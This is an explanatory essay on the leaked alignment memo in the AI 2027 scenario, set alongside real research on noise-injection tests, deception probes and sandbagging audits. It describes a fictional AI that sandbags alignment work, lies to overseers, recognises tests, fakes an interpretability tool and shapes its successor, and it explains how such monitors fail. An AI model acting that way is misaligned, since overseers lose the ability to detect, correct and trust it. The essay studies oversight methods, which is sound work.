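# The leaked misalignment memo in AI 2027: what it does in the story and how plausible it is

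## What is AI 2027, and what has happened in it before the leak?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month fictional history of the near future, published online on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In it, an American company builds artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at every mental task by the end of 2027. The company, OpenBrain, stands in for whichever American developer is in the lead, and its successive systems are called Agent-1 to Agent-4. In October 2027, someone leaks an internal OpenBrain memo to the New York Times. The memo argues that Agent-4 is working against the people who made it, and its publication leads the government to take a role in managing the company. Soon afterwards the story splits into two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and one in which humans stay in charge.

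AI 2027 has five authors. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, runs the group behind it and worked at OpenAI until 2024. When he resigned, he refused to sign a clause forbidding him to criticise the company, at the risk of losing equity worth millions. He has therefore been in a similar position to the insider whose decision to speak out the story depends on. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and did AI safety research before that. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student at the time, worked on the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

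The AI 2027 team started from the present and repeatedly wrote what they thought would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts of governments and companies, and took comments from more than a hundred people. This process led to the Race ending, in which OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. They then returned to a branching point in the autumn of 2027 and wrote the Slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They recommend neither ending as a roadmap, though they think choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race.

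Lifland said on a podcast released in August 2026, Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months were too short to solve the problem, but they could not make the geopolitics believable.

### How far the authors mean it as a forecast

The authors say their goal is predictive accuracy, though they also call the task impossible. Lifland's account to Filan reconciles the two fairly well. On the large questions (when such AI arrives, whether it shares its makers' goals, how deeply the government gets involved), the team tried to write what it thought most likely. It then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. For example, Lifland recalled a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% for the particular goals the team gave Agent-4.

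He also had a reason for including surprising events. Suppose there is a 3% chance of some wild event each month. A forecaster who writes down only the most likely outcome for each month will never include one, yet the chance of at least one in the thirty months from publication to October 2027 is about 60%. So a realistic scenario should contain some events that are each unlikely. The leak is probably best read as one of these. Government involvement in OpenBrain is one of the large questions, and a whistleblower with a memo is one way it could come about. Lifland introduces the leak with "by the way" in his own retelling of the plot.

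On launch day, Alexander told the podcaster Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that forecasts like this one usually end in total humiliation. His launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The year in the title was the one the authors considered most likely, and their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for AI that is broadly better than humans was around 2031 when the scenario came out. Since then the group has mostly tracked a milestone it calls the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the story a slightly stronger version arrives in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

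In August 2026 the AI Futures Project again moved its dates slightly earlier, and judged that the real world had been moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that speed, or in early 2028 at 60%. At 75%, the thirty months between publication and the leak would become forty, moving the leak from October 2027 to about August 2028. The project does not give this date itself; it follows from the arithmetic.

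Two details of that update matter for the leak. The authors' largest error so far was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey they used to measure this showed no movement, although they suspect that they chose a poor survey. Their forecasts also now assume that everybody goes as fast as the technology allows, so the forecasts leave out any slowdown caused by a scandal.

### AIs that do AI research

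The events of the 2027 chapters depend on OpenBrain using its AIs to build better AIs. AI 2027 measures the resulting speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, and it accounts for about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which the AIs do not speed up at first, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

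| Month of 2027 | Best system inside OpenBrain | Progress multiplier | Best OpenBrain system the public can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June | Agent-3 | 10 | Agent-1 |
| August | Agent-3 | 25 | Agent-3-mini |
| September | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

By September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person and each better at AI research than any human. Even with this workforce, AI 2027 limits the speedup in progress to a factor of 50 because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

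The table's last column matters as much as the multiplier. In September the public has a cut-down version of the previous system and does not know the current one exists.

### The Spec, and what it means for an AI to be misaligned

OpenBrain has a document, the Spec, that sets out the goals, rules and principles its AIs are meant to follow. Real companies publish similar documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The Spec contains a few broad aims, such as helping the user and obeying the law, and a long list of specific dos and don'ts.

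OpenBrain can train an AI on the Spec, but it can't look inside the AI to confirm that the training worked, because a modern AI is a vast network of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Its staff can only watch how the AI behaves and say that it seems to be following the Spec so far. An AI that has absorbed the Spec properly pursues the Spec's goals and follows its rules in all circumstances. Another AI might behave well only because doing so currently serves some other goal. The two can look the same on the tests that OpenBrain knows how to run.

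An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's Agent-2 as mostly aligned, with a tendency to flatter. Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile. It tries to produce what looks good to its overseers, and it is honest only about things that training can check. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, which means that its copies, as a collective, recognise that their goals differ from OpenBrain's and are willing to deceive the company to achieve their own.

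In the story, this results from ordinary training. Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at hard tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it cannot distinguish honest answers from those that only appear honest. Over many rounds, training reinforces whatever succeeds, including gaining knowledge and influence, and these become goals in their own right. AI 2027 compares the result to a chief executive who wants profit and treats regulation as an annoyance. Agent-4 has almost no concern for human preferences.

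One technical assumption makes the misalignment harder to spot. In March 2027 OpenBrain changes how its AIs reason. Earlier systems reasoned in written text, which people could read. Agent-3 and Agent-4 instead pass long strings of numbers back to themselves, in a format AI 2027 calls neuralese. Humans cannot read Agent-3's neuralese, and by September Agent-3, whose job is to monitor Agent-4, cannot read Agent-4's. AI 2027 concedes that the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and AI 2027 says the story would be importantly different and more optimistic. The leaked memo could also quote an AI's own written plans, which would leave much less to argue about.

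### January to September 2027

The secrecy begins in January, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 somehow got out of the company, it might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release it, which also lets the company concentrate on internal research. Only a small group, which AI 2027 calls the silo, knows what Agent-2 can do.

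*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts 200 OpenBrain staff in the group, of whom 140 work on making the AIs more capable and ten work on alignment. Another 50 members are government officials, all from the executive branch: the White House, the Departments of Defense and Energy, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the US AI Safety Institute. None represent Congress. The group also includes several Chinese spies. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because it regards the President as more or less the only person who could stop it. *AI 2027* presents Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to do so.

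In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and give them to DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company. The President considers nationalising OpenBrain but instead adds military and intelligence personnel to its security team. From then on, whenever someone at OpenBrain argues for caution, others object that China is close behind.

Agent-3 arrives in March, and in April the safety team tries to align it, with inconclusive results. As training goes on, the team catches Agent-3 lying less often, which could equally mean that it has become more honest or that it has become better at lying. The prevailing view at the company is that its methods seem to work and that the burden of proof is on doubters.

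In May, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly. Some foreigners and some people with suspect political views lose their access or their jobs. So do some who sympathise with AI safety, because OpenBrain fears they might blow the whistle. These losses barely affect OpenBrain's work because AIs now do so much of it. OpenBrain also tells Britain's AI Security Institute nothing. The institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain interprets "deployment" as covering only release to outsiders.

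In July the rival American companies begin to catch up with OpenBrain's older systems and push for regulation to slow it down, but they are too late because OpenBrain has the President's support. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but a tenth of the price and still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. An outside evaluator trains it further on public biological weapons data and finds it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. People use it heavily, and one American in ten considers an AI a close friend. Even so, 25% approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, and by August net approval is falling from -35% toward -40%. The public therefore already distrusts the company when the memo leaks in October.

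In August, the White House grasps how fast AI is progressing. The President asks whether the AIs are really on America's side, and OpenBrain tells him that they have been extensively tested and are fully obedient. A small group of officials still draws up a plan in case an AI goes rogue, which they consider unlikely, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for its datacentres. The government also wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. After August, any employee thinking of contacting a journalist has to take that surveillance into account. DeepCent is now two months behind, with a progress multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25.

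Agent-4 follows in September. The humans at OpenBrain can barely keep up with it, and they have handed it much of the company's daily work, including cybersecurity. Agent-4 does most of what they ask. AI 2027 argues that it has no reason to escape, because an AI that appears loyal will get to design its own successor, Agent-5, and can shape that system to its own goals. Then tests by Agent-3 turn up signs that Agent-4 is quietly sabotaging some of the alignment research, and OpenBrain's alignment researchers circulate a memo explaining their concerns. In a series of tense meetings, the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and build something more transparent, even if it is less capable. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could give China the lead, so Agent-4 keeps running.

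## What does the memo say, and how strong is its evidence?

AI 2027 never prints the memo. Readers have to piece together its contents from the September 2027 chapter and a long note attached to that chapter, which traces the goals of OpenBrain's AIs from Agent-2 to Agent-4.

In the chapter, Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to it, and instruments that read its internal activity keep picking up thoughts about deception and AI takeover. According to the chapter, either finding alone could be one more unexplained quirk of the kind AI researchers see all the time, but OpenBrain's alignment researchers conclude from the two together that Agent-4 is working against the company. The note adds a third piece of evidence, that the safety team's methods can't reliably detect or repair some misaligned models it built on purpose.

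### Noise that makes Agent-4 better

Small random changes to all of a model's weights should make it worse at nearly everything. An AI that is doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, may be an exception. Failing convincingly takes some skill, and the changes may damage that skill before they damage the ability the AI is hiding. So if an AI improves after these changes, it may have been sandbagging.

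In the story, adding noise improves Agent-4's results on some alignment tasks but not on most other tasks. This is because Agent-4 sandbags only on the small part of alignment research that it expects could solve the problem or expose its scheming. According to a footnote, Agent-4 knew OpenBrain might try this test, so it also did badly on some unrelated tasks that it guessed the testers would use for comparison. If it had guessed right, noise would have seemed to help on those tasks too, and the result would have looked like a general quirk. The memo's first piece of evidence therefore depends on a wrong guess by an AI that is better than any human at AI research.

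The scenario links here to a real experiment. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added noise of about a hundred strengths to eight language models and divided each model's best score under noise by its score without noise. This ratio stayed below about 1.15 when the models were doing their best, and ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3 when the researchers instructed them to do badly.

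Nobody instructs Agent-4 to do badly, and only one of the researchers' cases comes close to its situation. In that case, they told Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, to do its best on school maths problems. It then came across a developer's note warning that a model that scored too high would not be deployed. Mistral Large got about two thirds of thirty problems right, and two of the versions with added noise got all thirty.

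A later test was much harder and less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models for another team to audit. Three were honest, and two were sandbaggers, which underperformed unless a user supplied a password. The sandbaggers had learned to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. After 160 person-hours, the auditing team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar, a sandbagger, fit for release.

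The researchers tried the noise test after the game, when they already knew the answers. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was performing well. That difference is statistically detectable, but it is smaller than the scatter within each group (0.116 and 0.076). Assuming, as a simplification, that both groups roughly follow bell curves, a ratio of 1.09 is about as likely from an honest performance as from a sandbagged one, while a ratio of 1.2 is about four times as likely from a sandbagged one. The strength of this part of the memo therefore depends heavily on the size of Agent-4's improvement, which AI 2027 does not give.

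Taylor and colleagues also found that noise often improved the same models after they had received the password. An AI can perform below its best for innocent reasons, and noise may improve its performance in those cases too. This is an obvious alternative explanation for Agent-4's improvement under noise, because its training rewarded AI research far more than alignment.

### Probes that pick up thoughts of deception

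While an AI works, long lists of numbers called activations pass through its network. A probe is a small classifier that sorts these lists. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one of the simplest kinds. Researchers record a model's activations while it is being deceptive and while it is being honest, average each set, and subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. The difference gives a direction from honesty to deception in the space of activations. The probe scores each new activation by how far it lies along that direction and raises an alarm if the score is above some threshold.

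OpenBrain trains its probes on many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against humans, planting backdoors in code and persuading people to hand over power. It then runs them while the AI does its ordinary work. Probes don't require the AI to think in words, so they still work to some extent on Agent-4, whose neuralese nobody can read. AI 2027 compares them to EEG scans of the brain.

Agent-4 has an innocent reason to think about deception, because OpenBrain uses it for alignment research. The researchers answer that the probes also fire while Agent-4 is doing other things. That is a good answer, but it assumes the probes respond only to deception.

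Taylor and colleagues trained probes for each of their five models, arguably the best method available to the searching team in the first phase. The team saw that Cedar's scores were clearly high on many tasks but did not trust the probes enough to act on them. They had reason to be wary, because the other side had trained two of the models, one honest and one sandbagging, to overuse double negatives, which set off many false alarms. A third model, also honest, looked suspicious only because the team had compared its scores with too small a sample of ordinary conversations.

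The probes missed the second sandbagger, Oak, altogether. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, whereas Cedar underperformed on most tasks. Agent-4 also underperforms on a narrow set of tasks, so Oak is probably the closer comparison.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured probes by the chance that a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single general-purpose probe improved on the earlier standard by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved on it by up to 0.108. They advise deciding which type of deception to look for and building a probe for it. OpenBrain's collection of probes for particular bad behaviours fits this advice fairly well, though nobody there knows in advance what form Agent-4's deception would take.

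According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain, neutral examples learn shortcuts and fail after trivial changes to the text. Training on four different writing styles was enough to make them work on new styles. These probes detected that a model was operating under deceptive instructions, but not whether it had actually deceived anyone. Agent-4 has no deceptive instructions, so it is unclear whether these results apply to it.

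Training a probe also requires examples in which researchers know the AI is being honest. Taylor and colleagues point out that if the AI had hostile thoughts even during the supposedly honest examples, those thoughts would contaminate the baseline and make the AI's later scores too low. An Agent-4 that schemed all the time could therefore be harder to catch than one that schemed occasionally.

### Models built to be misaligned, and tests that Agent-4 recognises

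Model organisms are AIs that researchers make misaligned on purpose to study misalignment, the way biologists study a disease in mice. OpenBrain's safety team makes such models and then tries to correct them with its usual alignment methods. In the worst cases this fails, and the models pretend to be aligned during training and testing but behave very differently afterwards. According to the scenario's note, this is reasonably clear evidence that an adversarially misaligned model would stay misaligned through training and that OpenBrain would not be able to tell.

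It is still evidence about OpenBrain's methods, but according to the note, it does not establish that Agent-4 is misaligned. Taylor and colleagues' game had a similar result on a small scale, as the searching team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's written answers.

OpenBrain also uses honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. AI 2027 gives two examples from Agent-3's tests. In one, the employee who normally monitors the AI is on sick leave. In the other, an AI rights activist has got into the building and offers to move the AI to an unmonitored computer. Researchers can wipe the AI's memory and rerun the scene with changes.

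Agent-3 could already guess that such traps might be in use, although OpenBrain had removed mentions of them from its training data. Agent-4 recognises the tests more easily, because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and it behaves well in them. Agent-3 designs these tests but does not think carefully about whether they give the humans an accurate picture.

Agent-4 passes its tests, but this doesn't reassure the alignment researchers, because they have seen misaligned model organisms pass too. They would expect Agent-4 to behave well under test whether or not it was aligned, so the accusation depends on the noise test and the probes.

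### The reply inside OpenBrain

The note also gives the counterargument that probes and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) are prone to false positives. It adds that even if Agent-4 is misaligned, it surely can't do much harm while Agent-3 watches it inside a secure datacentre.

The first point is fair, and the research above mostly supports it. The second is much weaker by the scenario's own account. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so the evidence that the datacentre is secure comes largely from Agent-4 itself. Agent-3 checks every line of code, but a footnote estimates that OpenBrain could monitor only about a tenth of Agent-4's thinking if it used 1% of its computing power and the monitor needed a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4. Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's neuralese anyway.

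AI 2027 notes that Agent-4's scheming gets "sort of" caught, without conclusive evidence. Nobody catches Agent-4 in a forbidden act, and it leaves no written plan that a human could read. Every item in the memo is inferred from odd measurements, and direct evidence turns up only later, in the Slowdown ending.

The leak depends on Agent-4's scheming being caught, and in a footnote to the words "It gets caught", AI 2027 calls it very plausible that such scheming would go unnoticed. Agent-4 is somewhat superhuman at exactly the work involved, and a real company might put much less effort or expertise into looking. The AI Futures Project also suspects that Agent-4 might hardly need to sandbag or lie to shape its successor, which would leave much less to find.

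### How much do two weak signals add up to?

Both sides at OpenBrain accept the same measurements but disagree about how strong they are as evidence when taken together. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows why this disagreement matters.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. It multiplies the initial odds that Agent-4 is scheming by a likelihood ratio for each finding, which is the probability of the finding if Agent-4 is scheming divided by its probability if Agent-4 is not. Suppose a researcher at OpenBrain initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Agent-4 is scheming, or odds of 1 to 9.

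| Finding (invented numbers) | Probability if scheming | Probability if not scheming | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise improves some alignment work | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Probes fire during unrelated work | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Agent-4 passes the honeypot tests | 95% | 99% | 0.96 |
| Purpose-built misaligned models go undetected | same in both cases | same in both cases | 1 |

The last row has no direct effect, but it explains the row above it. Without the model organisms, the researcher might have expected a schemer to fall for a honeypot half the time. The third ratio would be about 0.5, and Agent-4's clean record would be real evidence in its favour.

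If the findings are independent, an innocent Agent-4 would set off both alarms only by coincidence, 4% of the time (20% of 20%). The ratios then multiply to about 15, and the odds become 15 to 9, a probability of about 63%.

Now suppose that the false alarms mostly have one cause. If Agent-4 is innocent, there is a 15% chance that some peculiarity sets off both tests at once. Otherwise, each test separately gives a false alarm about 6% of the time. An innocent Agent-4 still has a 20% chance of setting off each alarm, so nothing in the table changes. But it now sets off both about 15% of the time instead of 4%. The joint ratio for the two alarms drops from 16 to about 4, and the probability of scheming is 31%. One alarm alone would have made it 30%, so the second adds almost nothing.

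The alignment researchers are in effect making the first calculation when they argue that the anomalies form a pattern, and their opponents are making the second when they reply that every red flag could be a false positive. The result also depends on the starting probability, so someone who began at 1% would end at 13% with independent signals and 4% with a shared cause.

The story contains two good candidates for a shared cause. Agent-3 both ran the noise test and monitors Agent-4, and it is honest only about things its training could check. OpenBrain also developed its tools on earlier AIs, but Agent-4 thinks in a way that even Agent-3 finds alien. The researchers could look for a shared cause by repeating the tests without Agent-3 or by running them on copies of Agent-4 saved early in its training. The safety team's proposal to shelve Agent-4 until it finishes testing would give them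 time to do this.

Even the lower figure, a 31% chance that the company's entire research workforce is plotting against it, is very high and does not by itself justify carrying on. The leadership has to rely on the danger from DeepCent and on the claim that Agent-4 is under control. The claim about Agent-4 is the weakest argument anyone makes in the dispute.

### Could someone write this memo today?

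A company could probably run a version of every test in the memo on its current models. But a memo that rested only on noise tests and probes would be weak, because in Taylor and colleagues' game, capable people using methods of this kind were more suspicious of the honest models than of Cedar.

A real company would have some advantages over the searching team. The rules of the game did not allow the team to compare a model with the one it came from, whereas a company owns the earlier versions and knows how it trained each one. A company could also train the suspect model on a single correct example of the task, the method that worked best in the second phase. This restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, although during the game the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges, the only tasks on which Oak underperformed. The method sometimes improved honest models as well,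 so it is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. It also needs a correct example, which may not exist for open-ended alignment research.

These results come from one game with one searching team, and both sandbaggers started from the same base model. The sandbaggers had learned to underperform as a fixed habit, whereas a real schemer might have to work out when to underperform and how to hide it. Today's models do much of that sort of reasoning in text.

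A real memo could be much firmer than the fictional one if it quoted the model's written reasoning. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, Mistral Large got maths problems wrong after writing that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, so it would give a wrong one. A company that found passages like this in its own model's reasoning, during real work, would have evidence that a journalist or a senator could understand without knowing what a probe is. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models, without special training, probably could not sandbag in a way that reliably escaped detection, though they offer no strong assurance. OpenBrain gave up most of this kind of evidence in March 2027, when it let its AIs stop thinking in words.

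## What does the leak set off, and what does it change?

By October 2027 the memo is only a few weeks old, but OpenBrain's leadership has already heard its argument and kept Agent-4 running. Then someone gives the memo to the New York Times. AI 2027 never identifies the leaker, and the only clue is the word "Insider" in the Times headline, "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns".

The headline goes further than the memo, whose case rests on inferences from odd measurements. But "secret" is accurate, because the public had never heard of Agent-4 before this article.

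### From the article to the vote

The article also cites evaluations that the memo did not include, as far as the story describes it. In them, OpenBrain's AI was extremely capable of helping with biological weapons, highly persuasive, and able to automate most white-collar jobs. The AI Futures Project doesn't explain how the newspaper got these results, so the whistleblower presumably handed over more than one document. Even if the memo's warnings about misalignment were all false, readers would still have learned that OpenBrain was secretly running an AI that could take their jobs and help someone build a biological weapon.

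The public already disliked AI. By this point AIs do a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, although they have also created some new jobs and economists can't agree on the net effect. Unemployment has risen by about a percentage point in a year but is still well within its historical range. The article turns this dislike into a massive backlash, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, which have been trying to turn Americans against AI for years, make it worse. The tech industry and the intelligence agencies reply, without disputing the memo, that an arms race is under way, that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and that America has to get there first.

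Congress doesn't accept the answer and sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say their top priority is to stop AI, though some are thinking of jobs, others of misalignment and others of dangerous capabilities. A fifth of Americans now name AI as the most important problem facing the country. According to a footnote to the Slowdown ending, that is enough to put AI at the top of Gallup's polling list for the first time.

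America's allies are furious to discover that Washington has been keeping them happy with glimpses of obsolete models. In August, the White House had given its closest intelligence partners limited access to some copies of Agent-3, and a month later OpenBrain had Agent-4. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, which India, Israel, Russia and China join. China has an obvious interest in a pause, since DeepCent is behind and Chinese overtures about arms control had led nowhere in August.

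People in the White House were nervous before the memo came out. The speed of AI progress had surprised them repeatedly over the past year, and many were frightened, though a footnote adds that it isn't cool to admit it. They also worried that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful and that its aims might differ from the country's. The silo includes dozens of officials, so much of the article can't have been news to them, but the memo may have been. In August OpenBrain had assured the President that its systems were fully obedient, and AI 2027 doesn't say whether anyone in government had seen the researchers' case before the newspaper printed it.

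The government creates an Oversight Committee by amending its contract with OpenBrain, rather than by nationalising the company. The contract dates from 2026 and is a flexible kind of agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules. Several government employees join the company's leaders on the committee. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up the idea after intense protests by OpenBrain's employees, so he keeps his job even though he was in charge when the company declined to pause. The administration then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control but that the government has now established much-needed oversight. In the chapter, this announcement comes before the committee has heard the case against Agent-4.

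The worried researchers now brief the committee. In September they had asked their leadership to shelve Agent-4 until they could finish their tests, and they now ask for all internal use of it to stop. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on an AI that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is still only two months behind. A slowdown would lose the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably take military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute, and both options seem extreme and unlikely.

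The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise. Agent-4 would get extra safety training and better monitoring, and OpenBrain could continue at almost full speed. This moderate-sounding plan relies on the kind of training that had already left the safety team unsure whether Agent-3 had become more honest or just better at lying.

The story splits in two at the committee's 6-4 vote. The majority votes to keep using Agent-4 in one version and to slow down in the other.

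### The same evidence in front of different people

The committee's briefing contains no new evidence about Agent-4. The researchers had the same noise tests, probes and model organisms in September, and the other side had the same replies. The leak changes who hears the case and makes it riskier to reject. In September OpenBrain's leaders could reject it without anyone outside knowing the question had been raised, but in October they share the decision with government officials while Congress, the press and a hostile public watch.

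The same article, backlash and briefing precede both votes, so none of them can explain why the story ends one way or the other. Two members changing their minds would turn the 6-4 vote to continue into the 6-4 vote to slow down. The AI Futures Project attributes the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure as well as their own fears of misalignment". It gives no separate reason for the vote to continue, presumably because the China argument has prevailed all year.

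The authors wrote AI 2027's Race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to them. So they thought even a leak this damaging, with a backlash this large, would probably fail to stop Agent-4.

Most of the reactions in the October chapter also come to very little.

| Reaction in October 2027 | What comes of it in the Race ending | What comes of it in the Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
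| Public backlash | Most Americans favour talks with China in November, and the President ignores them | It helps to swing the vote, and the public stays angry afterwards |
| Congressional subpoenas | The story mentions no hearing and no new law | Congress passes a few payments for workers who have lost their jobs |
| Foreign demands for a pause | The President turns down large Chinese concessions | Diplomats discuss a pause in December and nothing happens |
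| White House alarm | The committee lets Agent-4 carry on | The committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain later shuts it down |

The backlash frightens the White House further, and only the White House changes how OpenBrain runs its AIs. Congress and foreign governments matter because they add to the pressure on the administration. Even if they did nothing in October, the committee could still exist and vote either way.

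### The Race ending: the warning signs go away

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain says publicly that it is making its AI both more capable and more trustworthy. In practice it makes small changes to the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique, and the warning signs disappear. The leadership is easily convinced that this has dealt with the risk. AI 2027 then states that the problem was real and the fixes didn't work.

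This outcome is worse than it looks because the warning signs were the only evidence anyone had. If a probe no longer fires, the training may have stopped Agent-4 from thinking about deception, or it may have taught Agent-4 to do so in a way the probe misses. The researchers who lost the vote keep looking for ways to test the fixes, but Agent-4 is now more careful to avoid proving them right.

Alexander told Patel that ten years ago, people would have said misalignment would become a serious worry when an AI lied to someone. AIs now lie all the time, he said, and people dismiss it because they understand how training produces it. He expects this to continue, with each new failure perhaps making the national news until the company trains it away, and the AI eventually making the last mistake that anyone worries about. In the Race ending, the October leak is something close to that mistake.

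The alignment team grows more suspicious. When its members ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it pretends that the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing answers. They write more urgent memos, which join a giant pile of warnings that the company is already ignoring. Nobody leaks these memos, and AI 2027 doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the government has told the public it has the matter under control, and a second story about suspicious readings would be weaker news than the first. Another is that the researchers have less to show a reporter than they had in September.

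The committee itself then becomes a reason for confidence. In November Agent-4 finishes its successor, Agent-5, which is secretly built to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 understands which evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure that none appears. It also produces reassuring evidence, including a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts that works correctly on every test case and then falsely reports that the real thoughts are harmless. AI 2027 doesn't present this as a hard feat of persuasion, because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists.

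Meanwhile, Chinese safety researchers have made their own case for worrying about misalignment, which frightens China's leader enough that he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America should not stop while it is winning, and he agrees. The leak gives humans about two months to act, but they use the time to reassure themselves. According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which they have any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

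### The Slowdown ending: how the accusation gets proved

Even after the committee votes to slow down, it doesn't switch Agent-4 off, because the faction that wants to go fast is still strong. The committee's first step is to lock the shared memory bank through which Agent-4's copies (half a million in this ending) have been exchanging thoughts directly. The copies then have to message each other in English on Slack, where people can read what they write. They may still be misaligned, but they can no longer coordinate easily.

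The copies also have to keep up their earlier lies, and some have to invent new lies to protect old ones. The alignment team looks for these new lies using weaker AIs that can read all of Slack, and trains a lie detector on the ones it finds. OpenBrain already had lie detectors, but they raised so many false alarms that the companies ignored them. The new one is trained on real lies told by the AI under suspicion, which the probes in the memo lacked.

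OpenBrain also quickly vets several dozen of the best outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project. The silo had about ten people with real alignment experience, so the newcomers roughly quintuple its expertise and make groupthink less likely.

The enlarged team suspects that Agent-4 has been hiding something in its research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. For the decisive test, the team takes copies of Agent-4 frozen one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolates them from each other, and asks each one the same questions about that research. Without communicating, the copies all settle on the same simple strategy of claiming that the techniques are too complicated for humans and giving explanations nobody can follow.

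This would probably have worked on officials, but the questioners are interpretability specialists who keep asking about details. The isolated copies can't coordinate their answers, so they tell contradictory lies. The team rechecks Agent-4's earlier statements with the new lie detector and gradually works out that it had mostly solved mechanistic interpretability. Agent-4 had kept the solution to itself so that it could align the next AI to its own goals instead of the Spec.

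Contradictions between copies of Agent-4 might not have been enough to show a plot, because an AI that doesn't know how it reached a result can make up an explanation, and two copies could make up different ones. The case becomes strong when the humans find that Agent-4's discoveries are complicated but understandable, and can therefore compare what it knew with what it told them. According to a footnote, the evidence is enough for OpenBrain's leadership and would be far more than enough for most people, which suggests that the leadership had been demanding a lot of proof. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models such as Agent-3.

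OpenBrain probably could have tried questioning several isolated copies of Agent-4 in September. In April it was already using a similar method on Agent-3, wiping its memory, giving it the same problem in a different framing, and reporting any mismatch to a human. But the alignment researchers lacked permission to interrupt the company's main workforce, enough specialists to cross-examine Agent-4, and time. The leak helps them get all three through the committee.

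A fairly serious objection to this part of the story is that Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily work, yet lets the committee lock its memory bank without a fight. Agent-4 may be brilliant at AI research but much worse at office politics. The committee may also have made the decision out of its sight and acted before it could respond, though that would require more discipline than OpenBrain has shown so far. If Agent-4 were good enough at persuasion, it would presumably steer the committee towards the other vote, and the story would become the Race ending.

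### The threat of another leak

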